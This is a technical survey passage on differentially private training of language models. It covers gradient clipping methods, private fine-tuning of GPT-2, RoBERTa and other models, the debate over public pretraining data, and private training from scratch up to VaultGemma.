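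The evidence on how sharing the matrix affects accuracy is mixed. In El Mais and colleagues' fine-tuning runs at ε = 3, separate matrices raised GPT-2's accuracy on SST-2 from 78.4% to 81.5%. Their non-private results for shared and separate matrices are identical to two decimals, including the standard deviation, which is odd for models that differ by 39 million trainable weights. When Ding and colleagues trained from scratch on film ratings at ε = 5, sharing the matrix consistently helped. The difference may arise because a pretrained model already has compatible input and output vectors, while a new one has to learn them from noisy gradients.

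### Clipping in groups

All the exact methods so far need the length of the whole gradient before they can scale any part of it. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-Wise Clipping* (He, Li and colleagues, 2022) removed this requirement by giving each group of parameters its own clipping norm. If each layer is a group, the software can clip a layer's gradients as soon as backpropagation computes them, without a second pass. On GPT-2, this used about as much memory as non-private training and was less than 15% slower.

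Unlike ghost clipping, per-layer clipping changes the update. With fixed clipping norms, accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8 fell from 73.9% to 67.8%. He et al. found that gradients were small in all layers at first and later grew larger in layers near the input, so no fixed set of norms suited the whole run.

One remedy is to adjust each layer's clipping threshold during training. At every step, the algorithm counts how many examples have gradients below the threshold, adds noise to the count, and moves the threshold toward a chosen quantile of the gradient lengths. The counts use 1 to 10% of the privacy budget. With adaptive thresholds, GPT-2 reached a BLEU score of 61.1 on restaurant descriptions at ε = 3, compared with 61.5 for ordinary clipping. The method saves little time when fine-tuning updates only a few parameters.

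### Models split across devices

Group-wise clipping matters more when a model doesn't fit on one device. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which take 350 GB even at two bytes each. Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers and passes small batches of examples from one GPU to the next, so the GPUs can work on different batches at the same time.

Ordinary clipping disrupts this schedule, because no GPU can scale its part of a gradient until it knows the length of the parts on all the others. Sending the lengths is cheap, but meanwhile each GPU has to do one of three things:

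- keep its unclipped gradients in memory and sit idle
- move them to the computer's main memory and back, which is slow
- discard them and compute them again

Waiting until the last group has finished reduces the number of interruptions, but the GPUs still have to store or recompute the gradients.

He et al. instead gave each GPU its own clipping norm. With K devices, they set the noise on device k to σ√K · Cₖ, where Cₖ is that device's norm, so the noise can be computed without the other devices' norms. This method adds more noise relative to each norm. With 16 devices, the noise is four times what a single group with the same norm would need.

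He and colleagues used this method to fine-tune GPT-3 with LoRA on fewer than 15,000 dialogues and their summaries. At ε = 1, the model scored 48.0 on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with human summaries. Without privacy, GPT-3 scored 53.8 and the largest GPT-2 scored 46.2. Per-device clipping therefore works at this scale, but there is no run of GPT-3 with ordinary clipping to show how much accuracy is lost by using separate norms. They also note that other ways of dividing a model, such as fully sharded data parallelism, can fit ordinary clipping better.

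### Estimating lengths for long contexts

At 4,096 tokens, ghost clipping needs 33.6 million numbers per example for each layer. The largest weight matrices inside the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters, have 8,192 × 2,048 entries, or 16.8 million. Forming the gradient is then the better exact method, but it is still expensive. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate the length instead:

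1. Draw a random matrix P with p rows and k columns, whose entries are Gaussian with variance 1/k.
2. Multiply the error signals by it, giving gP, which has only k columns.
3. Compute aᵀ(gP) and take its squared length.

The result equals the true squared length on average. The extra memory is about BkT + pk numbers, so it grows in proportion to T instead of T². Ullah and colleagues used k = 32.

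If the estimate is too low, the clipped gradient can be longer than C, so the usual privacy proof no longer applies. When a gradient is concentrated in a single component, the estimated squared length has a standard deviation of 25% of the true value. Ullah and colleagues therefore treat the sensitivity of each step as random. They bound its distribution by the worst case over all possible gradients and use that bound in a numerical accountant. For one dataset at ε = 0.7, this raised the required noise multiplier by 7%, from 4.073 to 4.354.

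For the largest layer, the method reduced peak memory by 39% and the arithmetic needed to find the lengths by 98%. Each layer was measured separately, so the saving for a whole training run is less certain. The memory saving should also shrink as a share of total memory in much longer contexts, because a layer's inputs and error signals grow with T while its gradient doesn't. The saving in arithmetic doesn't depend on T.

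Accuracy barely changed when they fine-tuned the whole model on sequences of 4,096 tokens at ε = 2.

| Task | Exact clipping | Randomized clipping |
|---|---|---|
| News classification, accuracy | 94.1% | 95.6% |
| Summaries of bills, ROUGE-1 | 0.483 | 0.480 |
| Question answering, exact match | 61.4% | 61.3% |

These tasks aren't very demanding tests, since private training with exact clipping at ε = 9 did slightly better than non-private training on two of them. At ε = 0.7, accuracy on the news task was 64.3% with randomized clipping and 67.1% with exact clipping. Results varied by 5 to 7 points between runs, so three runs of each method are too few to tell whether the difference is real.

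### Choosing a method

The table shows which methods suit different sequence lengths, layer sizes and hardware. Its thresholds are based on memory use, and forming the per-example gradients can be faster even at sequence lengths below them.

| Sequence length and layer size | Hardware | Method | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any length, up to about a million parameters | One GPU with a suitable compiler | Compiled, vectorized code | Stores every per-example gradient |
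| T below √(pd/2): 543 for a 768 × 768 layer, 1,448 for 2,048 × 2,048 | One GPU | Ghost clipping, with book-keeping if memory allows | About a quarter of the speed with book-keeping, more without |
| T above √(pd/2) in some layers | One GPU | Ghost norm or formed gradient, chosen for each layer | Memory for one layer's per-example gradients |
| T of 4,096 or more, with layers at least 2,048 wide | GPUs that each hold the whole model | Randomized clipping | Slightly more noise and a newer privacy proof |
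| Any length, when training updates most parameters and speed matters most | One GPU | Adaptive clipping by layer | Part of the privacy budget and more settings to tune |
| Any length, with a model too large for one device | Several GPUs in a pipeline | One clipping norm per device | More noise relative to each norm |
| Very large images | One GPU with little spare memory | One example at a time | Most of the GPU's parallel speed |

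## Fine-tuning a publicly pretrained transformer

A publicly pretrained transformer already models grammar and vocabulary well. Private fine-tuning continues its training with DP-SGD or DP-Adam on a smaller private dataset, and the stated ε covers only that dataset. In 2021, two groups brought such models within a few points of non-private accuracy. Other attempts published that year had an ε too large to give meaningful privacy or ran short of memory.

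### Early attempts

In *An Efficient DP-SGD Mechanism for Large Scale NLU Models* (2021), Dupuy, Arava and colleagues fine-tuned a small four-layer BERT on requests to voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. The model had to recognize what the speaker wanted and pick out the names in the request. Ordinary DP-SGD was up to 82 times slower than non-private training, so they averaged the gradients on each GPU and clipped only the average. This microbatch shortcut cut the slowdown to about a factor of two, but it protects a single example less well.

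BERT's error rates rose by less than 5% in relative terms, and on some datasets they fell, but the privacy guarantee was very weak. The paper reports the base-10 logarithm of ε, which ran from 1.7 to 11.1 for BERT, so ε ranged from about 50 to over 100 billion. Even at 50, the factor e^ε has 22 digits. The true guarantee may be weaker still, because each of the eight GPUs in the pseudocode adds its own noise. Independent draws partly cancel, so the total noise is about a third of the amount used in the paper's formula.

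Hoory, Tendler and colleagues (2021), in *Learning and Evaluating a Differentially Private Pre-trained Language Model*, studied private pretraining of BERT. According to Li and colleagues, Hoory's team had memory problems at the large batch sizes needed for high accuracy. However, Yu, Naik and colleagues (2021), in *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models*, say that the private model, with the help of extra text from the same field as the final task, achieved results comparable to a non-private model's.

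The small batches and low learning rates of ordinary fine-tuning made private training look worse than it was. Li and colleagues found that badly chosen settings can leave a private model little better than one with random weights. Yu and colleagues got only 53.1% on MNLI when they updated all of RoBERTa-base with DP-SGD at ε = 6.7, while Li and colleagues reached 82.5% with the same model at ε = 3. Yu and colleagues had used 16-bit arithmetic and a clipping norm of 10, a hundred times that of Li and colleagues. They later attributed the poor result to their settings and numerical precision.

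### The 2021 recipe

The procedure that Li and colleagues arrived at has six steps:

1. Start from a large pretrained model, preferably one whose pretraining resembles the task.
2. Phrase the task like the pretraining task. RoBERTa learned to fill in missing words, so to judge a film review, append "It was" and a blank, then compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible".
3. Set the clipping norm C to 0.1, so that clipping shortens almost every gradient.
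4. Combine a large batch with a high learning rate. The defaults were B = 1,024 and η = 0.001, which for E2E's 42,000 restaurant descriptions gives a sampling rate q of about 2.4%.
5. Choose the number of epochs (10 for E2E and 3 for the film reviews in SST-2), set δ to 1/(2N), compute σ from the target ε and train with DP-Adam.
6. Tune on one dataset and reuse the settings on others, keeping q constant instead of B. MNLI is about six times the size of SST-2, so its batches should be about six times as large.

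The last step limits the privacy loss from tuning on the private data. The reported ε for E2E doesn't count the tuning runs on E2E, but the other datasets needed almost no tuning of their own.

With a fixed number of steps, larger batches almost always improved accuracy at the same ε, but they required more computation. With a fixed number of epochs, they helped only with a higher learning rate. The paper shows the benefit of a small clipping threshold C only in charts.

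The usual way to turn RoBERTa into a classifier is to add a new output layer with random weights. The table compares this with phrasing the task as filling in a blank, at ε = 3. The QQP task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing.

| Dataset | RoBERTa-base, new layer | RoBERTa-base, blank | RoBERTa-large, new layer | RoBERTa-large, blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 86.1% | 91.9% | 90.7% | 93.0% |
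| QNLI | 84.6% | 87.4% | 88.9% | 90.8% |
| MNLI | 82.5% | 82.5% | 85.5% | 86.4% |
| QQP | 85.4% | 85.6% | 86.7% | 86.4% |

The benefit was largest on SST-2, the smallest dataset, and close to zero on MNLI and QQP, which have several times as many examples. A new layer has to learn everything from noisy gradients, which probably matters less when there are more examples, though four datasets are too few to be sure. On SST-2, choosing better words for the blank added another 1 to 2 points with privacy but made no significant difference without it.

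### How close private models came

Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on E2E and also trained the same network on E2E from random weights. The table gives the BLEU scores.

| Starting point | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained GPT-2 | 61.5 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| Random weights | 15.5 | 24.2 | 65.7 |

Yu and colleagues independently got similar classification results with LoRA, training corrections with 0.94% as many parameters as the model. The next table compares the two groups' results for RoBERTa-large.

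| Method | ε | MNLI | QQP | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, with a blank to fill in | 3 | 86.4% | 86.4% | 90.8% | 93.0% |
| All weights, with a blank to fill in | 8 | 87.0% | 87.5% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| LoRA | 6.7 | 87.8% | 87.4% | 90.8% | 95.3% |
| All weights, no privacy | None | 90.2% | 92.2% | 94.7% | 96.4% |

The second and third rows have similar guarantees, because the ε of 8 falls to about 7 under the numerical accountant Yu and colleagues used. Private accuracy was within 6 points of non-private accuracy on every dataset, but that is still a substantial loss for some uses. On SST-2, the drop from 96.4% to 93.0% nearly doubles the share of reviews the model gets wrong.

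Yu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was, as far as they knew, the largest model yet trained with differential privacy. On DART, a set of Wikipedia tables with matching sentences, it scored 43.8 BLEU at ε = 6.8, against 48.1 without privacy. LoRA saved memory and time more clearly than it improved accuracy. On RoBERTa-large it needed 6.1 GB of memory, while updating all the weights took 27.9 GB and 2.6 times as long per epoch. It also lets an organization with many private tasks keep one copy of the base model and store only a small correction for each task.

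For dialogue, the best private model was DialoGPT-medium, a version of GPT-2 also trained on Reddit conversations. At ε = 8 it reached a perplexity of 16.8 on Persona-Chat, lower than the 17.5 of the non-private system that won a public competition on this task. People rated its replies 3.09 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for the same model without privacy and 3.74 for human-written replies. With 20 raters judging five dialogues each, the difference between the private and non-private versions is well within the margin of error.

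In the dialogue result, the guarantee of ε = 8 applies to a single record, which is one reply together with the conversation that led to it. A long conversation produces many overlapping records, so by group privacy the guarantee for the whole conversation is much weaker.

### Why pretraining helps so much

On E2E at ε = 8, private training lowered the BLEU score by 6.3 points for the pretrained model and by 41.5 points for the one trained from random weights. A shortage of data explains little of that gap, because the 42,000 examples were enough for the second model to score 65.7 without privacy.

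DP-SGD limits how much a network can learn from its private training data. A network with random weights has to change a great deal before it can write a sentence. A pretrained model starts close to a good solution, so it has less to learn in the small steps that a fixed ε allows. Tramèr and Boneh's fixed image features help for the same reason.

The patterns a pretrained model still has to learn also tend to be the ones that noise obscures least. GPT-2 can already form English sentences, so on E2E it mostly has to learn to turn a list of fields, such as a restaurant's name and price range, into a description. Nearly every example demonstrates this, so the per-example gradients should largely agree and their average should stand out from the noise. A network without pretraining must also learn words that occur in only a few descriptions, and DP-SGD makes such rare patterns hard to learn.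 This explanation is an inference, since neither group measured how closely the gradients agreed.

The dialogue runs give some direct evidence that pretraining close to the private task helps more under privacy. Without privacy, the extra Reddit pretraining gave DialoGPT-medium a perplexity 7% lower than GPT-2-medium's. At ε = 3, it was 15% lower.

### The dispute over public pretraining

If most of a model's ability comes from pretraining, the pretraining data deserve as much scrutiny as the private data. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) argue in *Position* that much of this research gives a misleading picture of privacy. Two of them had contributed to it, Tramèr to the recipe of Li and colleagues and Kamath to the LoRA experiments of Yu and colleagues.

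Their main objection is that text anyone can download may still be private. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' messages at ε = 0.1 and promises that the model preserves privacy. A user called Peter W. starts typing a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. Peter W. is a real person, and GPT-2 did memorize his contact details, which he had once included in a document sent to the government. The company's guarantee is mathematically correct, but it covers only the messages used for fine-tuning, not the pretraining data that contained his details.

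Some people never chose to publish their data. GPT-2's training data included several thousand chat messages about politics whose writers probably didn't know that anyone had recorded them. Tramèr and colleagues cite a news report that a coding assistant memorized a cryptocurrency wallet key that a programmer had uploaded by accident, and that another user withdrew the money. They worry that when a model advertised as private leaks such details, people will lose trust in differential privacy even where it covers all the data, as in a census.

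There are several replies to this:

- The harm came from publishing the data, not from training on it. Tramèr and colleagues answer that a model can spread a detail far beyond the place where someone posted it. They compare this to doxing, which does harm even when the personal details it gathers were already available somewhere.
- GPT-2 and RoBERTa are already public, so any privacy loss from their pretraining has already happened. Yu and colleagues made this point in 2021. It is reasonable for research on old models, but it doesn't justify pretraining a new model on newly collected text, and a fine-tuned copy can still expose Peter W.'s number to new users.
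- Companies can explain what the guarantee covers. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that this would work, because people already struggle to understand differential privacy when there is only one kind of data.

Stating that ε covers only the fine-tuning records would remove the misleading claim, but it would not protect people whose information is in the pretraining data. Pretraining only on carefully selected text, or on text whose owners had agreed to its use, could protect them, and Li and colleagues also recommend better-curated public collections. Another option is to pretrain with DP-SGD as well, but protecting each sentence separately would not be enough if the same phone number appeared in many sentences.

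Tramèr and colleagues also argue that the usual benchmarks exaggerate the benefit of pretraining. All ten CIFAR-10 classes appear in ImageNet, so a network pretrained on ImageNet can recognize cats and airplanes before private training begins. CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned web images, correctly labels 96.2% of CIFAR-10 without using the CIFAR-10 training images, so ε is zero. That is higher than the 94.7% that De and colleagues reached at ε = 1 with ImageNet pretraining. Other experiments used Google's JFT images as the "public" pretraining data and ImageNet as the "private" fine-tuning data, even though any researcher could get ImageNet but not JFT. The language experiments have a similar weakness, because the pretraining and fine-tuning text both came mostly from the web.

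Truly sensitive data may look quite different from public pretraining data. On PCam, a medical image dataset, a large model pretrained on web images reached only 59.6% accuracy without fine-tuning, slightly better than guessing. Later evidence is more encouraging. Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that Berrada and colleagues came close to the best non-private results on chest X-rays in 2023 by private fine-tuning, but object that they did not compare this with private training from scratch. Mokhtari and colleagues have since made that comparison on retinal photographs and found that ImageNet pretraining helped even there, though the benefit is probably smaller than they reported.

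The last objection is that private fine-tuning can protect the people in the training data but expose the model's users. It works best with large models, and a model too large for a phone or laptop has to run on somebody's server, so users must send their private text there. A smaller model fine-tuned without DP could run locally, but it might leak its training data. Encryption methods that let a server compute on data it can't read could protect both groups, but according to the paper they were several orders of magnitude too slow for large models.

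This argument was somewhat overstated for the models of 2021. Tramèr and colleagues wrote that the models in private fine-tuning research were 100 to 10,000 times the size of MobileBERT, a phone model with 25 million parameters. But RoBERTa-large is only 14 times the size of MobileBERT, and GPT-2 XL is 60 times its size. Tramèr and colleagues have since noted strong interest in small models that run on users' devices, and suggest training small models to imitate large ones. The argument still applies when only a very large model is accurate enough.

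Most of these objections also apply to models trained without privacy. Tramèr and colleagues reply that such models don't come with a promise of privacy, which is a fair answer to the first objection. The dependence on outside servers is a drawback of large models in general, and DP-SGD adds to it only when privacy is the reason for choosing a larger model.

### Private fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

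One recent experiment avoids part of the benchmark problem by using data that really are private. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter code-completion model on internal code from JetBrains, a maker of programming tools. The model fills in missing code using the code before and after the gap. They trained it using LoRA for one pass over 80,000 examples at ε ≈ 30, and compared it with a non-private model trained on 8 million examples. The table gives scores on code that neither model had seen.

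| Model | Overlap with the real code | Rating by a language model | Longest run of matching lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 69.3 | 0.676 | 0.532 |
| Private, 80,000 examples | 74.8 | 0.730 | 0.613 |
| Non-private, 8 million examples | 75.3 | 0.753 | 0.643 |

The private model achieved 92% of the non-private model's improvement on the first measure and 70 to 73% on the other two. Grigorenko and colleagues call the differences statistically insignificant, but on the second and third measures they are several times the reported margins of error. Since the non-private model also had a hundred times as much data, the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from privacy.

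The guarantee is weak because, at ε = 30, the definition allows one record to make an outcome about 10 trillion times as likely. Grigorenko and colleagues chose this value over ε = 4 because it balanced privacy and quality better. To support their choice, they tested an attack that tries to tell whether a piece of code was in the training data. The attack's success fell from 0.901 to 0.606, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That is real protection against this attack, but their noise multiplier of 0.27 is below the threshold of 0.31 that Ertan and van Dijk's theorem gives for a one-epoch run of 156 steps. An attacker who saw every update would therefore have a provable advantage over guessing. The experiment was for research only, and JetBrains has not deployed the model.

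Organizations can also use private fine-tuning to produce synthetic data. An organization privately fine-tunes a language model on its records, uses the model to generate new ones, and shares those instead of the originals. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the new text has the same guarantee as the model, and others can train and tune on it any number of times without raising ε. The text also reflects the model's weaknesses, including its poor handling of rare cases. *SynBench* found that using a larger model doesn't reliably help.

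Much recent research tries to reduce the remaining loss of accuracy by changing where noise is added or how much. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, trains LoRA corrections and uses reinforcement learning to adjust the noise multiplier. Such changes need checking because some weaken the standard privacy guarantee.

In the subspace method of Zheng and colleagues, for example, finding the directions privately lowered MNLI accuracy at ε = 4 from 86.8% to 35.8%, a larger drop than on SST-2 and little better than guessing. In the pseudocode, the private stage also starts from the weights left by the search for directions. If that search used the private data without noise, the model had learned much of the task before the privacy accounting began. That would help explain why lowering ε from 4 to 1 reduced accuracy by only 0.3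 points.

Although the importance of batch size was known from work in 2021, these experiments used small batches, which also held back LoRA. It reached only 43.3% on MNLI, whereas Yu and colleagues had reached 83.5% with the same model at ε = 6.7, using the same clipping norm and batches of 2,000.

Another approach gives less weight to harmless words, which make up most of a private text. Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Token-Weighted Differential Privacy for LLMs*, use software to mark sensitive tokens, such as names and places, and reduce the weight of most other tokens to about 0.2 when computing a record's gradient. They then clip the whole gradient and add noise as usual, training for a few short epochs with a high noise multiplier. Because each record's gradient is still clipped, the standard privacy accounting can cover this stage.

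The method is less targeted than its description suggests. The weights only increase the share of the gradient that comes from sensitive tokens. They don't concentrate the noise on the parameters that store secrets, because the noise is equally strong in every direction.

The larger problem is that the paper offers the method as a quick repair for a model already fine-tuned without privacy. That first stage used the same records without noise, so the ε of the second stage does not apply to the finished model, though the added noise may well make memorized secrets harder to extract. Fine-tuning first on text with the sensitive tokens removed is safer and, according to the paper, cuts training time by about 90%. If that first stage runs without noise, however, its protection depends on the redaction software finding every secret, and a sentence can reveal an illness without containing a name.

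People check a 1% sample of the sentences for such mistakes, and the researchers also send that sample to GPT-4o through OpenAI's servers. With real private data, the GPT-4o check would disclose some of the text to an outside company.

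## Training a transformer privately from scratch

Private fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data unprotected. Training from random weights with DP-SGD throughout extends the privacy guarantee, measured by ε, to all the text that shapes the weights. This is much harder, and GPT-2 scored low on the restaurant descriptions when trained this way. The more successful attempts used far more data, and far more computation than the same models would need without privacy.

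### A keyboard model with 1.35 million parameters

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) trained a small LSTM to predict the next word someone types on a phone. Its privacy unit was all the text from one person, because people may type the same password many times and a guarantee for each example would protect it poorly.

To limit a person's whole contribution, they changed the training step:

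1. Include each user independently with probability q.
2. For each chosen user, copy the current weights and train the copy on that user's text alone, with 20 small steps of ordinary SGD.
3. Subtract the old weights from the new ones and clip the difference to a fixed length, which was 15 in the main run.
4. Average the clipped differences, add Gaussian noise and apply the result to the shared weights.

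The privacy argument is the same as for DP-SGD, except that the weight change computed from one person's data replaces the gradient of one example. Twenty local steps move the weights further than a single gradient step, so training needs fewer noisy rounds.

The data were Reddit posts by 763,430 users, with 1,600 tokens from each. The table shows the share of next words the model predicted correctly after 5,000 rounds, at δ = 10⁻⁹.

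| Noise on each weight of the average | Users per round | ε | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | No privacy | 17.62% |
| 0.003 | 5,000 | 4.6 | 17.49% |
| 0.006 | 1,667 | 2.3 | 17.04% |
| 0.012 | 1,250 | 2.0 | 16.33% |

At ε = 4.6, private training lowered accuracy by 0.13 points and took about 60 times as much computation. The drop in accuracy is small compared with that from training on other people's text instead. In a separate test by McMahan and colleagues, accuracy fell by 2.5 points when they trained on public posts rather than text more typical of phone keyboards.

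The private accuracies are estimates because runs with 5,000 users per round took too much compute to repeat. McMahan and colleagues instead trained with 100 users per round, added only the noise a larger group would need, and computed ε for the larger group. To test this shortcut, they compared 100 and 1,250 users at the same noise level and found nearly identical accuracy curves. Later research on scaling relied on the same idea.

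A language model also needs a fixed vocabulary before training starts, and picking the most frequent words from private text would leak some information. McMahan and colleagues avoided this by taking their 10,000-word vocabulary from a different collection of text.

### BERT-Large and batches of two million

In *Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT* (2021), Anil, Kumar and colleagues trained BERT-Large from random weights. This transformer has 340 million parameters, about 250 times as many as the keyboard model. Their training data was Wikipedia and a collection of books, split into 346 million examples of two sentences each. Each example had 128 tokens, 20 of which were hidden for the model to predict.

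They ran every private experiment for 20,000 steps with DP-Adam, using the compiled, vectorized code that Subramani and colleagues developed. They used gradient accumulation for the largest batches, which didn't fit in memory.

| Batch size | ε | Passes through the data | Hidden tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 5.36 | 1.9 | 38.5% |
| 65,536 | 1.08 | 3.8 | 33.2% |
| 65,536 | 10.6 | 3.8 | 42.9% |
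| 2,097,152 | 5.36 | 121 | 60.5% |
| 32,768 | No privacy | 1.3 | about 70% |

Making the batch 64 times as large raised accuracy by 22 points, because it reduced the noise on the average gradient. Increasing ε tenfold raised accuracy by less than 10 points. But the number of steps was fixed, so the largest batch required 64 times the computation of the smallest. The run with the largest batch processed about 90 times as many examples as the non-private run and was still almost 10 points less accurate.

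The guarantee is somewhat weaker than the ε of 5.36 implies. Anil and colleagues tried 30 combinations of settings at the smallest batch size, and ε doesn't include the privacy loss from that search. The ε also applies to a single example, which is a pair of sentences. The pairs contain 692 million sentences in total, but only 389 million distinct ones, so each distinct sentence occurs in nearly two examples on average. By group privacy, the guarantee for a sentence in two examples is only ε = 10.7.

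### Noise that inflates the weights

Larger batches weren't enough by themselves. Anil and colleagues also found that DP-SGD's noise can gradually stop a transformer from learning by interacting with layer normalization.

Layer normalization subtracts the mean from a layer's outputs and divides them by their standard deviation. If the layer's weights W double, its outputs double, and so do their mean and standard deviation, so the normalized values stay the same. Such a layer is scale-invariant, because the loss depends on the direction of W but not on its length. For any α > 0,

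L(αW) = L(W)

Differentiating both sides with respect to W gives

∇L(αW) = (1/α) · ∇L(W)

Weights that are ten times as long therefore have a gradient one-tenth as long and need a step ten times as large to turn by the same angle. With plain gradient descent, the layer then turns a hundred times more slowly.

Ordinary training lengthens such weights too, but DP-SGD's noise does so much faster. In a space with many dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly at right angles to W, so adding it makes W longer. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths add up. Suppose W has length 10 and the noise in each update has length 1. After 10,000 steps, the length of W is about

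√(10² + 10,000 · 1²) ≈ 100

and learning in that layer has nearly stopped. Clipping hides part of the problem, since a gradient still longer than C keeps the length C after clipping, but the larger angle per step is lost in any case.

Weight decay counters this growth by multiplying all the weights by a number slightly below 1 at every step. In the example, W has length 10, so its squared length is 100. Shrinking W by 0.5% per step reduces the squared length by about 1%, or 1, which cancels what the noise adds and keeps W near its original length.

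The best of the 30 trials set the weight decay to 1.0, compared with 0.01 in the original BERT. This was the top of the range searched, so a higher value might have done better. The same trial used a clipping norm of 0.003, in line with the very small values that work best in private fine-tuning. Anil and colleagues don't report a run that changes only the weight decay, so the size of its effect is unclear, though the mechanism follows from the algebra.

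One could instead remove the part of the noise that lengthens the weights, but this requires knowing which layers are scale-invariant, which is hard to determine automatically in BERT. BERT adds embeddings from three tables (for tokens, positions and sentences) before normalization, so the tables are scale-invariant as a group but not individually.

### Growing the batch during training

Anil and colleagues also tracked the ratio of the summed gradient's length to the noise's length. This ratio fell during training because the gradients shrank while the noise stayed the same. A large batch is therefore most useful late in the run.

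"Large-Scale Differentially Private BERT" started with batches of 262,144 examples and raised the size in stages to 1,048,576 over the first 7,500 steps. This matched the accuracy of a run that used the larger size throughout, with 14% fewer examples. The only change to the privacy accounting is that the accountant computes each step's Rényi divergence from that step's own sampling rate, then adds the divergences up as usual.

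A 14% saving is small compared with a ninetyfold increase in computation. Choosing the right model size can save much more, but Anil and colleagues trained only one size.

### How loss depends on size, steps and noise

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from the resources that go into training it. For ordinary language models, the main resource is computation. Training takes roughly

6 · M · B · S · T

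arithmetic operations, where M is the number of parameters, S the number of tokens per sequence and T the number of steps. A common rule for non-private training is to use about 20 tokens per parameter. With DP-SGD, the best choice also depends on ε and on the number of records N, which makes a direct search over all combinations unaffordable.

McKenna and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming that ε, N and B affect the loss only through the noise-batch ratio. They trained BERT-type models in seven sizes, from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, at 18 noise-batch ratios from 2⁻²³ to 2⁻⁶, and without noise. Each run lasted 128,000 steps on sequences of 512 tokens, and they tried three learning rates.

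The measured losses fluctuate, so they smoothed them and required the loss to fall with more steps and rise with more noise. For runs longer than 128,000 steps, they fitted the curve

L = E + A/T^a

separately for each model size and noise level, where E is the loss that endless training would approach. Between the measured sizes and noise levels, they interpolated. They also tried a single formula for the loss, with one added term for noise, but it failed at high noise. On logarithmic axes, the loss follows an S-shaped curve as noise increases, not a straight line.

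To find the best training plan for a given computing budget, ε and N:

1. List the combinations of model size, batch size and steps that use exactly that amount of computation.
2. For each one, use a privacy accountant to find the smallest allowed noise-batch ratio.
3. Look up the predicted loss for that model size, number of steps and noise-batch ratio.
4. Choose the combination with the lowest loss.

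Only the original runs require training. The rest is accounting and interpolation, so repeating the search for other values of ε and N takes almost no additional compute.

### Smaller models and longer training

With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion under the non-private rule. In most settings, the best private model is at least ten times smaller than the non-private one. A smaller model needs less computation per example, which leaves more for large batches. For ε between 1 and 10, the best private training runs typically use between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, instead of the non-private 20.

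McKenna and colleagues compared their optimized plans with three fixed ones, each using 10¹⁹ operations and 10 million records. The first trained a 335-million-parameter model with batches of 1,295, close to what the non-private rule gives. The second trained the smallest model with batches of 283,061, as an expert on DP-SGD might. The third lay between them. Over the usual range of ε, the optimized plan matched the best of the three with a fifth of the computation, and matched the first with less than a hundredth.

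Unlike in ordinary training, extra computation also eventually stops helping. Once the batch is large enough, increasing it further barely lowers the noise-batch ratio, and taking more steps requires more noise. The table shows roughly where this happens at ε = 4.

| Records | Useful computation (operations) | Best model size | Batch size | Steps | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 4.6 million | 4,100 | 1,800 | 6.65 |
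| 1 million | 8.8 × 10¹⁸ | 19 million | 23,000 | 6,500 | 4.62 |
| 10 million | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 49 million | 220,000 | 11,000 | 2.81 |
| 100 million | 4.4 × 10²² | 330 million | 880,000 | 49,000 | 1.66 |
| 1 billion | 1.0 × 10²³ | 330 million | 880,000 | 110,000 | 1.23 |

With a million records, a hospital group or a bank would gain nothing from a model larger than about 19 million parameters, no matter how much compute it had. The last row probably reflects the limits of the search more than a real ceiling, since the best size stays at 330 million parameters and the loss falls only to 1.20 even at ε = 64.

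Between 100,000 and 100 million records, training on ten times as much data lowers the loss about as much as raising ε sixteenfold, without weakening anyone's privacy. For example, going from 100,000 to a million records at ε = 4 gives almost the same loss as staying at 100,000 and raising ε to 64. The same holds for each further tenfold increase up to 100 million.

### How far to trust the predictions

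All the experiments made slightly less than one pass through the data, but the recommended plans often require hundreds. The plan for 100 million records, for example, processes each one about 430 times. The predictions assume that a repeated sequence is as useful as a new one, which is doubtful. McKenna and colleagues suggest interpreting N as the number of people who each supply a steady stream of new text. That would make the assumption reasonable, but few real datasets are structured this way.

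One of their tests also contradicted the central assumption that batch size matters only through the noise-batch ratio. When they trained the smallest model at a fixed ratio of 2⁻¹⁵, batches of 128 gave a final loss of 3.59 and batches of 8,192 gave 4.06. They had expected larger batches to do at least as well. They ruled out the learning rate and overfitting, and saw the same pattern in separate training code, but found no explanation. The effect was weaker in a larger model, and batches of 2,048 and 8,192 gave similar results, so predictions for the very large batches used in real private training may be less affected.

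The exact numbers also come from one type of model and one dataset, so the general advice to use a small model and a large batch seems more reliable than any particular entry in the table.

### VaultGemma

Google tested the approach on a much larger run in 2025. It used DP-SGD from the first step to train VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters based on the company's Gemma 2 models. The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) gives the model's design and settings, and the table compares them with those of the two earlier models.

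| | Keyboard LSTM | BERT-Large | VaultGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.35 million | 340 million | 1 billion |
| Privacy unit | One person's text | Two sentences | 1,024 tokens |
| Number of units | 763,430 | 346 million | about 12.7 billion |
| Expected batch size | 5,000 | 2.1 million | 517,989 |
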